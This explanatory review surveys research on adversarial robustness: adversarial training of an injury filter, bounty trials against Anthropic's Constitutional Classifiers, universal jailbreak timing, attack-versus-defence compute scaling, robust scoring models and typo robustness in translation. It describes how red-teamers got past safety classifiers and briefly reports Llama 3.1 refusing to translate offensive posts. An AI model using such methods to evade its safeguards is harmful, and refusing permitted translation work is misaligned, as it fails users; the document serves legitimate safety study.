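This result doesn't show that adversarial training made accidental failures rarer. There were only two misses before the training, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one injury in 100,000, researchers would need to test it on about 300,000 injuries without a single miss. At the rate injuries occurred here, people would have to label about 12 million examples to find that many.

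Doubling the effort an attacker needs to find each failure also falls far short of preventing failures. In eight hours with the tool, a contractor would find about 18 failures instead of 37, which is still too many where a single failure is catastrophic.

The times also depend on who is attacking the classifier. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, in which the text only implied an injury. One researcher rated ten rewrites per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The researcher found the rewrites that fooled the trained classifiers somewhat less blatant. But members of the research team found failures with direct, explicit injuries when they used the tool themselves.

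The team later assessed their results more harshly than they had in the paper. They had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they concluded that they had fallen well short. After publication, one of them spent about 40 minutes writing an explicitly violent continuation to which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of injury, low enough to pass the filter. They also found that at a threshold of 50%, the classifier would have accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation. Most tool-assisted rewrites contained injuries, so the classifier had evidently not learned to recognise those injuries with any confidence.

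The team suspected much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' rewrites. They thought more frequent retraining and more blatant examples might have worked better, so they did not treat the project as proof that adversarial training can't achieve high reliability.

### Safety classifiers tested by hundreds of attackers

AI companies now use classifiers to block dangerous conversations with chatbots, such as those about making chemical or biological weapons. Testers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a subject.

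*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to guard its Claude chatbot. One checks the user's input and another checks the chatbot's output. Language models wrote most of the training data, following a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The data included translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, as well as new jailbreak attempts that a model wrote from descriptions of existing techniques. Training on these adversarial texts seems to differ from adversarial training in the strict sense, in which a program searches for texts that fool the current classifier.

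About 183 people attacked a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No submitted jailbreak got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, although nine of the 113 submissions got more than six answers at that level. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot. An improved version focused on chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the paper's evidence for it comes from automated tests.

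A public trial with eight questions about chemical weapons followed in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier for participants than a real attack would be, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

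#### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems under human attack. The first used separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025. The second used an "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the input. The third added a classifier that uses less compute and screens all conversations first. The fourth replaced this added classifier with a check on the chatbot's internal activations, which uses even less compute.

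The table shows the number of "high-risk" failures, meaning attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
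| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Refusals have clearly fallen since the 2025 prototype. At the prototype's rate of 44%, a classifier would refuse 440,000 of every million queries, while the final system flagged about 500. Some of those 500 may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals could be even lower. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation.

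The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker, because it is based on a single failure. If the final system failed as often per query as the oldest one, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the reward programme for the two-stage system found none either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result depended on who was attacking, as it did with the injury filter.

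Cunningham and colleagues also appear to have used attacks by people as training data. For one automated test, they included only attackers whose conversations had never been used for training, which implies that they had trained on other attackers' conversations. But the human trials don't show how much of the robustness came from adversarial examples, because they compared whole systems that differed mainly in design.

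Results from other developers are harder to find. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI periodically invites outsiders to private campaigns to attack its safeguards on biological risks, but it gives no results.

### What the hours measure

Studies count attackers' time differently. Ziegler and colleagues divided all the time contractors spent with the tool, including failed attempts, by the number of failures found. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one high-risk failure in their final system took 30 hours to discover, but all the attackers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. By Ziegler and colleagues' method, the time to failure would be 1,736 hours, about 4,000 times the 26 minutes for the injury filter. Even this ratio is not a fair comparison of the two classifiers, because Ziegler and colleagues counted a single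 missed sentence as a failure, while Cunningham and colleagues required a strategy that worked on most of the questions.

Time comparisons are more informative when the same testers attack similar systems with the same goal. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes such tests. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The increase reflects everything the developers changed, so it can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. The institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

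Some newer tests measure the cost of an attack in dollars because programs do most of the attacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for one leading model, and that attempts on two others had not succeeded after more than $14,200.

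## How model size and computing budget change the result

The effort needed to break a classifier also depends on the model's size and on how much computation its developers used to defend it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied model size, attack effort and adversarial training separately. They used ten sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a newer family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

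The researchers turned each language model into a classifier by replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) with one that outputs a label. They then fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of a task. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy they recorded for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Task | What the classifier decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
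|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Do two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

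All the attacks add a short string of tokens and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The main one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to improve the string step by step, much as HotFlip does. BEAST builds its string one token at a time without gradients, and a third attack tries random strings. Success rates count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

Added tokens rarely change the right answer, so these tests mostly avoid the disputes about synonym swaps. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an earlier post on the project, points out that a spam email is still spam with a few tokens appended. That post leaves synonym swaps and rephrasing to future work, so the results don't show how model size affects robustness to word substitutions or to rewriting of the whole text.

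### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. The trend was less steady on Spam, where the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Qwen2.5 gave a similar picture. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

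Even where size helps defend against attacks, models must grow a great deal. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on earlier results from the project, Gleave (2024) said that attack success on Spam fell from about 90% to 10% as models grew roughly a thousandfold.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, also found no steady benefit from size. They attacked 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. To their knowledge, none had undergone adversarial training. The middle-sized model was generally the most robust, and the largest was the easiest to mislead by inserting an unrelated sentence.

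### More attack effort gives steady gains

Attack effort had a much more regular effect than model size. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's computation, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and an attack succeeds on 1% of texts. With 100 times the computation, the odds rise tenfold and the success rate becomes about 9%. Another factor of 100 raises it to about 50%.

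A low attack success rate at one budget is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low at a larger budget. The slope $a$ was often slightly smaller for larger models, so an attacker gained less from extra effort. There were exceptions, such as BEAST on Spam, where larger models had steeper slopes.

Howe and colleagues usually express computation as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. Pythia models of every size were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a given number of attack steps is the same share for each size, even though each step takes more computation on a larger model.

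### Fewer examples, more computation

The adversarial training starts from the fine-tuned classifiers and repeats these steps:

1. The program attacks 200 training texts with GCG and adds the results to a pool.
2. It draws 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data, with at most 800 from the pool. Once the pool is large enough, it favours texts with a high loss and recent texts, which are less likely to have gone stale.
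3. The classifier trains on these examples.
4. The program makes the attack stronger for the next round, going from 8 search steps at the start to 64 at the end.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, even though the attack ran for 128 steps at test time. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient, but they were less compute-efficient because each round requires more computation on a larger model. A model that is ten times as large and needs half as many rounds uses about five times as much computation.

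Large models' advantage in rounds may come mostly from a better start. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started ahead kept its lead but didn't widen it.

### Comparing the costs of attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation spent on adversarial training against the computation that GCG needed per text to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic. A line with slope $s$ on such a plot means

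$$A = C D^{s},$$

where $D$ is the defender's computation, $A$ is the attacker's computation per text, and $C$ is a constant for each model.

Take $s = 0.5$ as an example. When the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, times as much computation to keep the success rate at 2%. An attacker who also doubles spending does better than 2%. The gap grows with scale:

| Defender's computation | Attacker's computation for 2% success |
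|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32 |

With a slope of 1, the two columns would be identical. A slope above 1 would favour the defender.

The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size in the comparison. The paper does not give their values, so the 0.5 above is only an illustration. In the talk the year before, Gleave had said that the attacker's compute grows in proportion to the defender's, which would be a slope of 1. The later result is less favourable to the defence, and it was worse still when the attack differed from the one used in training.

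The slope describes how the computation needed for attack and defence grows, not which side needs more. Gleave said that defence took orders of magnitude more computation than attack. However, the defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs computation for every text. At a 2% success rate, an attacker also has to try about 50 texts on average for each success.

### Would very large models reverse the advantage?

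Attackers needed more computation against larger models when the relative amount of computation used for defence was the same. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking very large models could eventually take more computation than defending them.

This could happen even if every slope stays below 1, because $C$ can grow with model size. How soon depends on how fast $C$ grows. Suppose the defender spends a thousandth of the pretraining computation, and the attacker needs a millionth per text. The attacker's share would have to rise 1,000-fold to match the defender's. That would take a model 1,000 times as large if the share rose tenfold with every tenfold increase in model size, but about ten billion times as large if the share only doubled each time. The paper does not estimate this rate.

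In the paper's other results, adversarial training did not widen the lead of large models, so their higher curves may largely reflect the lead they already had. That lead depended on the task, and the compute comparisons cover Spam, IMDB and Harmless but not WordLength, where larger models were no more robust.

The measurements are also imprecise at such low success rates. The test sets had 500 texts, so a 2% rate is about ten successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. The curves in the Spam plot stop at 6.7 billion parameters, so they leave out the largest Pythia model.

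Attackers and defenders could also change their methods. Howe and colleagues note that perturbing a model's internal representations finds training examples with less computation than GCG, and might improve the slope for the defender. A more efficient attack would worsen it. The prediction is therefore a conjecture about a trend, and it is safer to conclude that attackers gained more from extra computation at every model size compared. Larger models may also attract more effort from attackers because, as Gleave points out, they are more valuable to exploit.

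### Attacks and positions not seen in training

Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, the weaker attack. Training on random strings helped much less against GCG, lowering its success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and helping larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule for spotting odd endings, and that larger models needed stronger attacks to learn anything new.

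The added string always came at the end of the text during training, but the researchers also tested attacks that put it elsewhere. When the attack put the string 90% of the way through the text on Spam, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably robust, though that test used only one random seed.

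The models had apparently learned something about where the attack text appears, as well as how to ignore it. The large drops in GCG's success rate are therefore weaker evidence that a deployed spam filter would resist attacks, because a spammer can put text anywhere.

### Models that score texts

A classifier compares its output for one text with a fixed boundary, whereas a scoring model's number for a text matters only relative to the numbers for other texts. If the best relevant search result scores 8 and an irrelevant page scores 5, an attacker has to raise the page's score above 8, but for another query a score of 6 might be enough.

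Tamber and colleagues studied three kinds of scoring model:

- A retriever converts the query and each passage into separate vectors and measures how closely they align.
- A reranker reads the query together with each passage on a shortlist.
- A reward model scores chatbot answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots.

The retriever had about 110 million parameters, the reranker 0.6 billion and the main reward model 3 billion.

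Some attacks edited an irrelevant passage or a bad answer until it outscored the good ones. The edits were simple changes to characters and words, HotFlip swaps, or swaps that a language model proposed. Injection attacks inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if the text's score rose. Against the search models, another injection attack inserted the query into an irrelevant passage.

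#### The training methods

For most alterations, the program adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

$$w \, \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the score and $w$ the strength of the training. If an edit raises a score from 2 to 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the edit lowers the score, there is no penalty.

For each text, the combined method picks one of three alterations at random (simple edits, HotFlip swaps or injections) and also perturbs all the embeddings with projected gradient descent (PGD). Tamber and colleagues also tried training on paraphrases, but left them out of the combination because they gave little protection.

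The table shows the results for the reranker. The three edit columns give the average number of steps an attack needed, counting failed attacks as 512, the maximum. Higher is better in these columns, but lower is better for sentence injection. The task score rates the first ten search results from 0 to 100.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection success | Task score |
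|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

#### What transferred

Training the reranker on one kind of edit also protected it against other kinds, but training on edits hardly protected it against injections, or vice versa. Training on simple edits, which needs no gradients, protected it against language-model swaps about as well as HotFlip training did. PGD gave weaker protection against edits. Injection training nearly eliminated successful sentence injections but made the reranker slightly easier to break with edits.

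Reward models were an exception. Injection training raised the average number of HotFlip steps needed from 94 to 142, compared with 123 after PGD training.

The combined method gave broad protection, but edit attacks against the combined reranker still eventually succeeded on 81% to 95% of texts. The retriever gained even less. HotFlip still succeeded every time, though it needed 24 steps instead of 16. Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller search budget made adversarial training look much more effective than it was. This fits Howe and colleagues' experiments, where attacks improved steadily with extra effort.

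Some of these successes may not be errors, because hundreds of edits can change what a passage is about. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage described trees. After 113 language-model swaps, the passage was nonsense, but its second half described rats craving coffee, so it was no longer entirely off topic.

#### Effects on ordinary performance

The combined method raised the retriever's average task score from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4, while the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. Adversarial training therefore did not noticeably harm ordinary performance, and the evidence that it improves performance is stronger for search than for reward models. These results used training strengths tuned on clean data, and stronger training could reduce ordinary performance more.

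PGD alone gave the retriever its highest task score on clean data, 58.1, but protected it against edits less well than training on simple edits did.

Tamber and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. A chatbot in training works somewhat like an attacker, because it learns to write whatever scores highly, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. For a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, a language model acting as judge preferred the version trained with the medium-strength combined reward model in 46% of comparisons and the version trained with the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%. The rest were ties. The judge also favoured chatbots trained with a stronger combined reward model, even though that reward model had a higher loss on clean data than the ordinary one, so better accuracy on clean data probably doesn't explain the improvement.

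## Random and natural noise in translation, with and without robust training

Most faulty text that reaches a translation system comes from people who typed too fast or can't spell, not from attackers. Researchers often imitate these errors with random typos, which a program inserts without using the model. Natural errors are mistakes that people really made, collected from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history. Worst-case changes are found by searching for edits that harm a particular model's output.

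Robustness to one kind of noise need not carry over to another. Suppose a sentence allows 80 swaps of neighbouring letters and exactly one of them ruins the translation. A single random swap has a 1 in 80 chance of being that one, so the average score hardly changes, but an attacker who tries all 80 will always find it. Natural errors differ from random typos because they often follow pronunciation or grammar. For example, a German who writes "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless") has spelt it as it sounds.

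### Noise in models from 2017

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three recurrent models that translated into English. To add natural errors, they built look-up tables of misspellings from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' essays, and replaced every word that had an entry. This changed 40% to 51% of the test words, depending on the language. To add synthetic noise, they swapped two letters, scrambled a word's letters or replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, which affected nearly every word.

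One of the models, Nematus, scored 34.2 BLEU on clean German text. Its score fell to 10.7 with natural errors, 3.4 with letter swaps and 0.6 with keyboard typos. A German speaker, by contrast, translated a scrambled passage without trouble.

Belinkov and Bisk then took a model that builds each word's vector from its letters and trained it on noisy copies of the training data. The table shows its BLEU scores for German-to-English translation.

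| Training text | Clean | Letter swaps | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Letter swaps | 32.66 | 34.76 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Scrambled words | 33.65 | 33.44 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 10.13 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Scrambled words, typos and natural errors | 31.29 | 30.93 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

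Training on keyboard typos made the model robust to keyboard typos but did not help with natural errors. Training on scrambled words helped with scrambling and with swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but not with other kinds of noise. Only the model trained on the mixture in the last row did well in every column, though it lost 3.5 points on clean text.

The score of 34.59 on natural errors is less impressive than it looks because the training and test errors came from the same look-up table. The German table had only 1,344 words, with about 2.5 misspellings each. Since 37% of the 4 million training words were replaced, each misspelling appeared about 440 times on average, and the model could learn it like any other word. The correct spellings of those words never appeared in training, which probably explains the model's poor score on clean text.

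Belinkov and Bisk call this black-box adversarial training, but by the definition used here it is training on noise.

### Why a later study found the opposite

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used the same translation benchmark and sources of natural errors, but with a Transformer that also reads words letter by letter. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance each of having a letter deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped.

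When 39% of German words contained natural errors, this training raised BLEU from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. It recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point, rising for French and falling for German and Czech.

The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the conflict:

- Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise included no deletions or insertions. Yet omitted letters made up 32% of about 40 natural German errors that they examined by hand, and errors based on sound made up another 34%.
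- They altered nearly every word, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues left most words clean.
- They made each noisy training set once. Karpukhin and colleagues made new typos in every pass through the data, so the model could not memorise them.

An ablation by Karpukhin and colleagues suggests that the kind of typo mattered most. They trained each model with one kind of typo in 10% of the words and tested it on German text with heavy natural errors. Deletions raised BLEU by 4.90 points, insertions by 2.51 and swaps by 1.55, while substitutions lowered it by 0.50. Removing deletions from the full mixture lowered BLEU from 23.34 to 14.96. The low typo rate may explain why scores on clean text barely changed, but neither study varied the rate on its own.

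The benefit was small at realistic error rates. When natural errors affected 1.6% to 3.3% of words, the training changed BLEU by between −0.12 and +1.15 points. It had no clear effect on MTNT, a test set of Reddit posts, where BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English.

### Large models without robust training

Translation has since moved to much larger models. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four systems:

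- OPUS, a set of Transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on one language pair
- NLLB, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters that covers 202 languages
- Tower, a language model with 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2 and tuned for translation
- GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model whose size and training data are not public.

None of the three open systems used a technique designed to make it robust. For GPT-3.5, outsiders can't tell.

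The researchers tested translation between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese on FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test set. A program swapped two neighbouring characters, dropped one, doubled one or replaced one with the character on a neighbouring key, in 10% to 100% of the words. For Korean, it first broke each syllable block into the individual letters that people type. The researchers gave the COMET metric the clean source sentence, so that typos in the source could not directly distort its scores.

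#### COMET-slope

To express each model's decline as one number, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line to the scores:

$$\text{COMET}(p) - \text{COMET}(0) \approx s\,p,$$

where $p$ is the share of corrupted words. The slope $s$ is the COMET-slope. It estimates how many points the model would lose if every word had a typo, so values closer to zero are better. The line has to pass through zero, since a text without typos loses nothing, and ordinary least squares then gives

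$$s = \frac{\sum_k p_k d_k}{\sum_k p_k^2},$$

with $d_k$ for the change in score at noise level $p_k$.

Suppose a model loses 3 points when 20% of the words have typos, 8 points at 50% and 20 points at 100%. The slope is $-(0.6 + 4 + 20)/(0.04 + 0.25 + 1)$, or −19.1. This result depends mostly on the text with a typo in every word, which contributes 20 of the 24.6 in the numerator, while the text with typos in 20% of its words contributes 0.6. COMET-slope therefore mainly describes behaviour under much heavier noise than people normally produce.

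#### The slopes

The table gives the clean COMET scores and the slopes for English to German.

| Model | Clean score | Swapped | Dropped | Doubled | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |

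The clean scores span about four points, while the slopes for swapped letters span about 70. The difference between clean quality and robustness is even clearer in French to English, where OPUS and NLLB scored almost the same on clean text, at 89.21 and 89.25, but had slopes for swaps of −66.00 and −20.75.

OPUS's slope comes from a fitted line, not a measured loss, and may overstate the loss when every word has a typo. It implies a score of 11 at that level of noise, but Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET gave even a file of empty lines 33.5. If 2% of the words had swapped letters, the fitted lines would predict a loss of about 1.5 points for OPUS and less than 0.1 for GPT-3.5.

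GPT-3.5's advantage nearly disappeared when it translated from Korean. Its slope for swaps was −20.89, compared with −22.89 for NLLB. In the other seven directions, it lost fewer than 7 points. Both models still produced fluent English as the French source became noisier, so a reader who sees only the translation may not notice that it is wrong.

### What could explain the difference

Size and the number of languages might explain why OPUS is less robust, since it is by far the smallest system and the only one limited to a single language pair. Peters and Martins tested three more models on English-to-French translation with swaps. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the 3.3-billion version. M2M, an earlier multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS. A 600-million-parameter NLLB, trained to imitate a much larger model, fell in between.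 Being large and multilingual is therefore not enough to make a model robust. Size did not reliably protect Howe and colleagues' classifiers either.

Differences between tokenisers, the programs that split text into word pieces, don't explain the differences in robustness either. Typos turn familiar words into strings that the tokeniser has to break up. On English text with keyboard typos, the number of pieces per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. OPUS had the largest increase, as one would expect, but NLLB had the smallest and was still far less robust than GPT-3.5. In Korean, swaps changed Tower's pieces much less than NLLB's, yet NLLB lost fewer points.

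That leaves the training data, which differ between all these systems in amount, source and cleanliness. A model trained on a lot of web text has presumably seen many misspellings, so it may have accidentally received something like Karpukhin and colleagues' training. Comparing finished systems can't test this. A proper test would train models of the same design on the same text, with the misspellings corrected for only some of them.

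The comparison also can't show that robust training has become unnecessary, because Peters and Martins didn't apply it to any of the large models, and it might still have improved them. The slopes average over randomly placed typos, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who uses gradients to pick the most damaging ones, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did.

### Reddit posts and tweets

Misspellings are only a small part of what makes social media text hard to translate. About 2.2% of the English words in MTNT are misspelt, but the posts also contain slang, new names, emoticons and deliberate short forms such as "catho" for the French "catholique", none of which resemble random typos.

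To isolate the effect of non-standard spelling, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, a set of mostly Twitter posts that people had corrected by hand. The posts have no reference translations. The researchers therefore translated each post twice, once as written ($x_n$) and once in its corrected form ($x_c$), and compared the outputs $y_n$ and $y_c$ with COMETKiwi, a model that estimates quality without a reference:

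$$\Delta\text{QE} = \text{QE}(x_c, y_c) - \text{QE}(x_c, y_n).$$

A value near zero means that the original spelling did little harm. About 7% of the words in the English posts were non-standard.

| Model | FLORES, English–French | MTNT, English–French | MTNT after fine-tuning | ΔQE, English–German tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | 77.51 | 79.37 | 6.54 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | 79.20 | 80.85 | 2.73 |
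| Tower | 88.79 | 80.65 | | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | 81.33 | | 1.15 |

The models rank in the same order in every column. GPT-3.5 led OPUS by about one point on FLORES and nearly four on Reddit posts. The wider gap on Reddit could come from better handling of errors or from more familiarity with how people write there. Fine-tuning OPUS on MTNT's training posts closed about half of that gap, which suggests that familiarity explains part of it. The tweets are better evidence about spelling, because each model translated the same message with and without the non-standard forms.

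### Correcting the text first

Running a spelling corrector before the translation model requires no retraining and also works with closed systems. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google's tools, accepting the first suggestion for every error. On text with natural errors, Google Translate's BLEU rose from 16.7 to 21.4 for French and from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, still far below the scores of 43.3 and 38.7 on clean text. For Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of word forms, BLEU fell from 12.3 to 11.2.

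Peters and Martins compared JamSpell, a fast spellchecker that looks at three words at a time, with a corrector they built by fine-tuning mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. For English to French, the mT5 corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points when at least half of the words had typos. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5's score fell slightly. On clean text, the mT5 corrector lowered scores by at most 0.11 points and JamSpell by at most half a point.

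Both correctors lowered translation scores on MTNT posts by at least one point for every model. With Tower, mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations and worsened 34.5%, while JamSpell improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%. Neither corrector had been trained on such text, and a post with one misspelling has little to fix and many unusual words that a corrector can wrongly change. Always picking the best of the three translations (uncorrected or with either corrector) would have raised OPUS's score by about one point, to 78.65, while fine-tuning OPUS on similar posts raised it by almost two.

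### Language models tested since 2025

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open language models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their program, MulTypo, imitates human typing errors by using each language's keyboard layout, swapping letters only when they are typed with different hands, and putting more errors in longer words. In six of seven languages, readers found its typos significantly more natural than random ones.

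The researchers used a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to compare these typos with random ones and with real errors from Wikipedia. The table shows the model's FLORES translation scores, where higher is better.

| Errors per 100 words | Random typos | MulTypo | Wikipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.47 | 35.35 | 35.20 |
| 40 | 30.16 | 31.39 | 28.12 |
| 70 | 24.21 | 29.68 | 22.47 |

At 10 errors per 100 words, the kind of error made almost no difference. At 70, the model scored 7 points lower with real errors than with simulated typing, so even a careful simulation can make a model look more robust than it is. Part of the gap may not reflect a lack of robustness, because the Wikipedia collection includes some edits that replace a word with one of different meaning. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models handle realistic typos better because similar ones appeared in their pretraining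 data.

Larger models were more robust to typos only in some model families. Averaged over translation and four other kinds of test, 10 typos per 100 words lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9% and the largest's by 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on text without typos but didn't make the models more robust. Gemma models also lost more when translating into English than out of it, so typos in other languages lowered their scores more than typos in English.

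A chat model can also fail in ways that older systems could not. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) adds errors to the prompts given to several models. Under very heavy noise, GPT-4o commented on the typos and offered to help with the translation, and another output described the text as a cipher. *Lius* (2026) presents a translation model for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. In the paper's examples, the model often recovered the meaning of misspelt words but sometimes added unrelated words when words were missing.

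#### When the reference decides the score

A translator can render "ouiii" in a French user's post as "yes" or "yesss", and a metric will give a higher score to whichever matches the reference, a problem that typos don't raise. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared four test sets and found that their human translators had followed different rules. In RoCS-MT, a set of Reddit posts, people corrected the spelling before translating. In PFSMB, a French set, they fixed typos but kept slang, abbreviations and repeated letters.

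These rules had large effects on scores. Many posts in one set of French tweets begin with a list of usernames. NLLB mostly copied the names, while the language models left them out and scored up to about 10 COMET points lower. When the prompt for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 explained how to treat such features, its score rose by up to about 9 points and matched NLLB's, although its ability to understand noisy text had not changed. On RoCS-MT, by contrast, instructions to preserve informal style lowered Gemma's score.

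Llama 3.1 refused to translate 3% of the PFSMB posts, mostly on the grounds that the content was offensive, and up to 8% when prompted to preserve swearing. Refusals lower the average score, just as mistranslations do.

Nishimwe and colleagues also found that COMETKiwi gave lower scores to translations that kept the most non-standard style. The ΔQE figures for tweets may therefore penalise keeping a tweet's informal tone in German as well as mistranslating its meaning.

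Some failures were real misunderstandings. One French post spells "s'il te plaît" ("please") as "stoplé", roughly how it sounds. Gemma translated it as "stopped", with and without style instructions.

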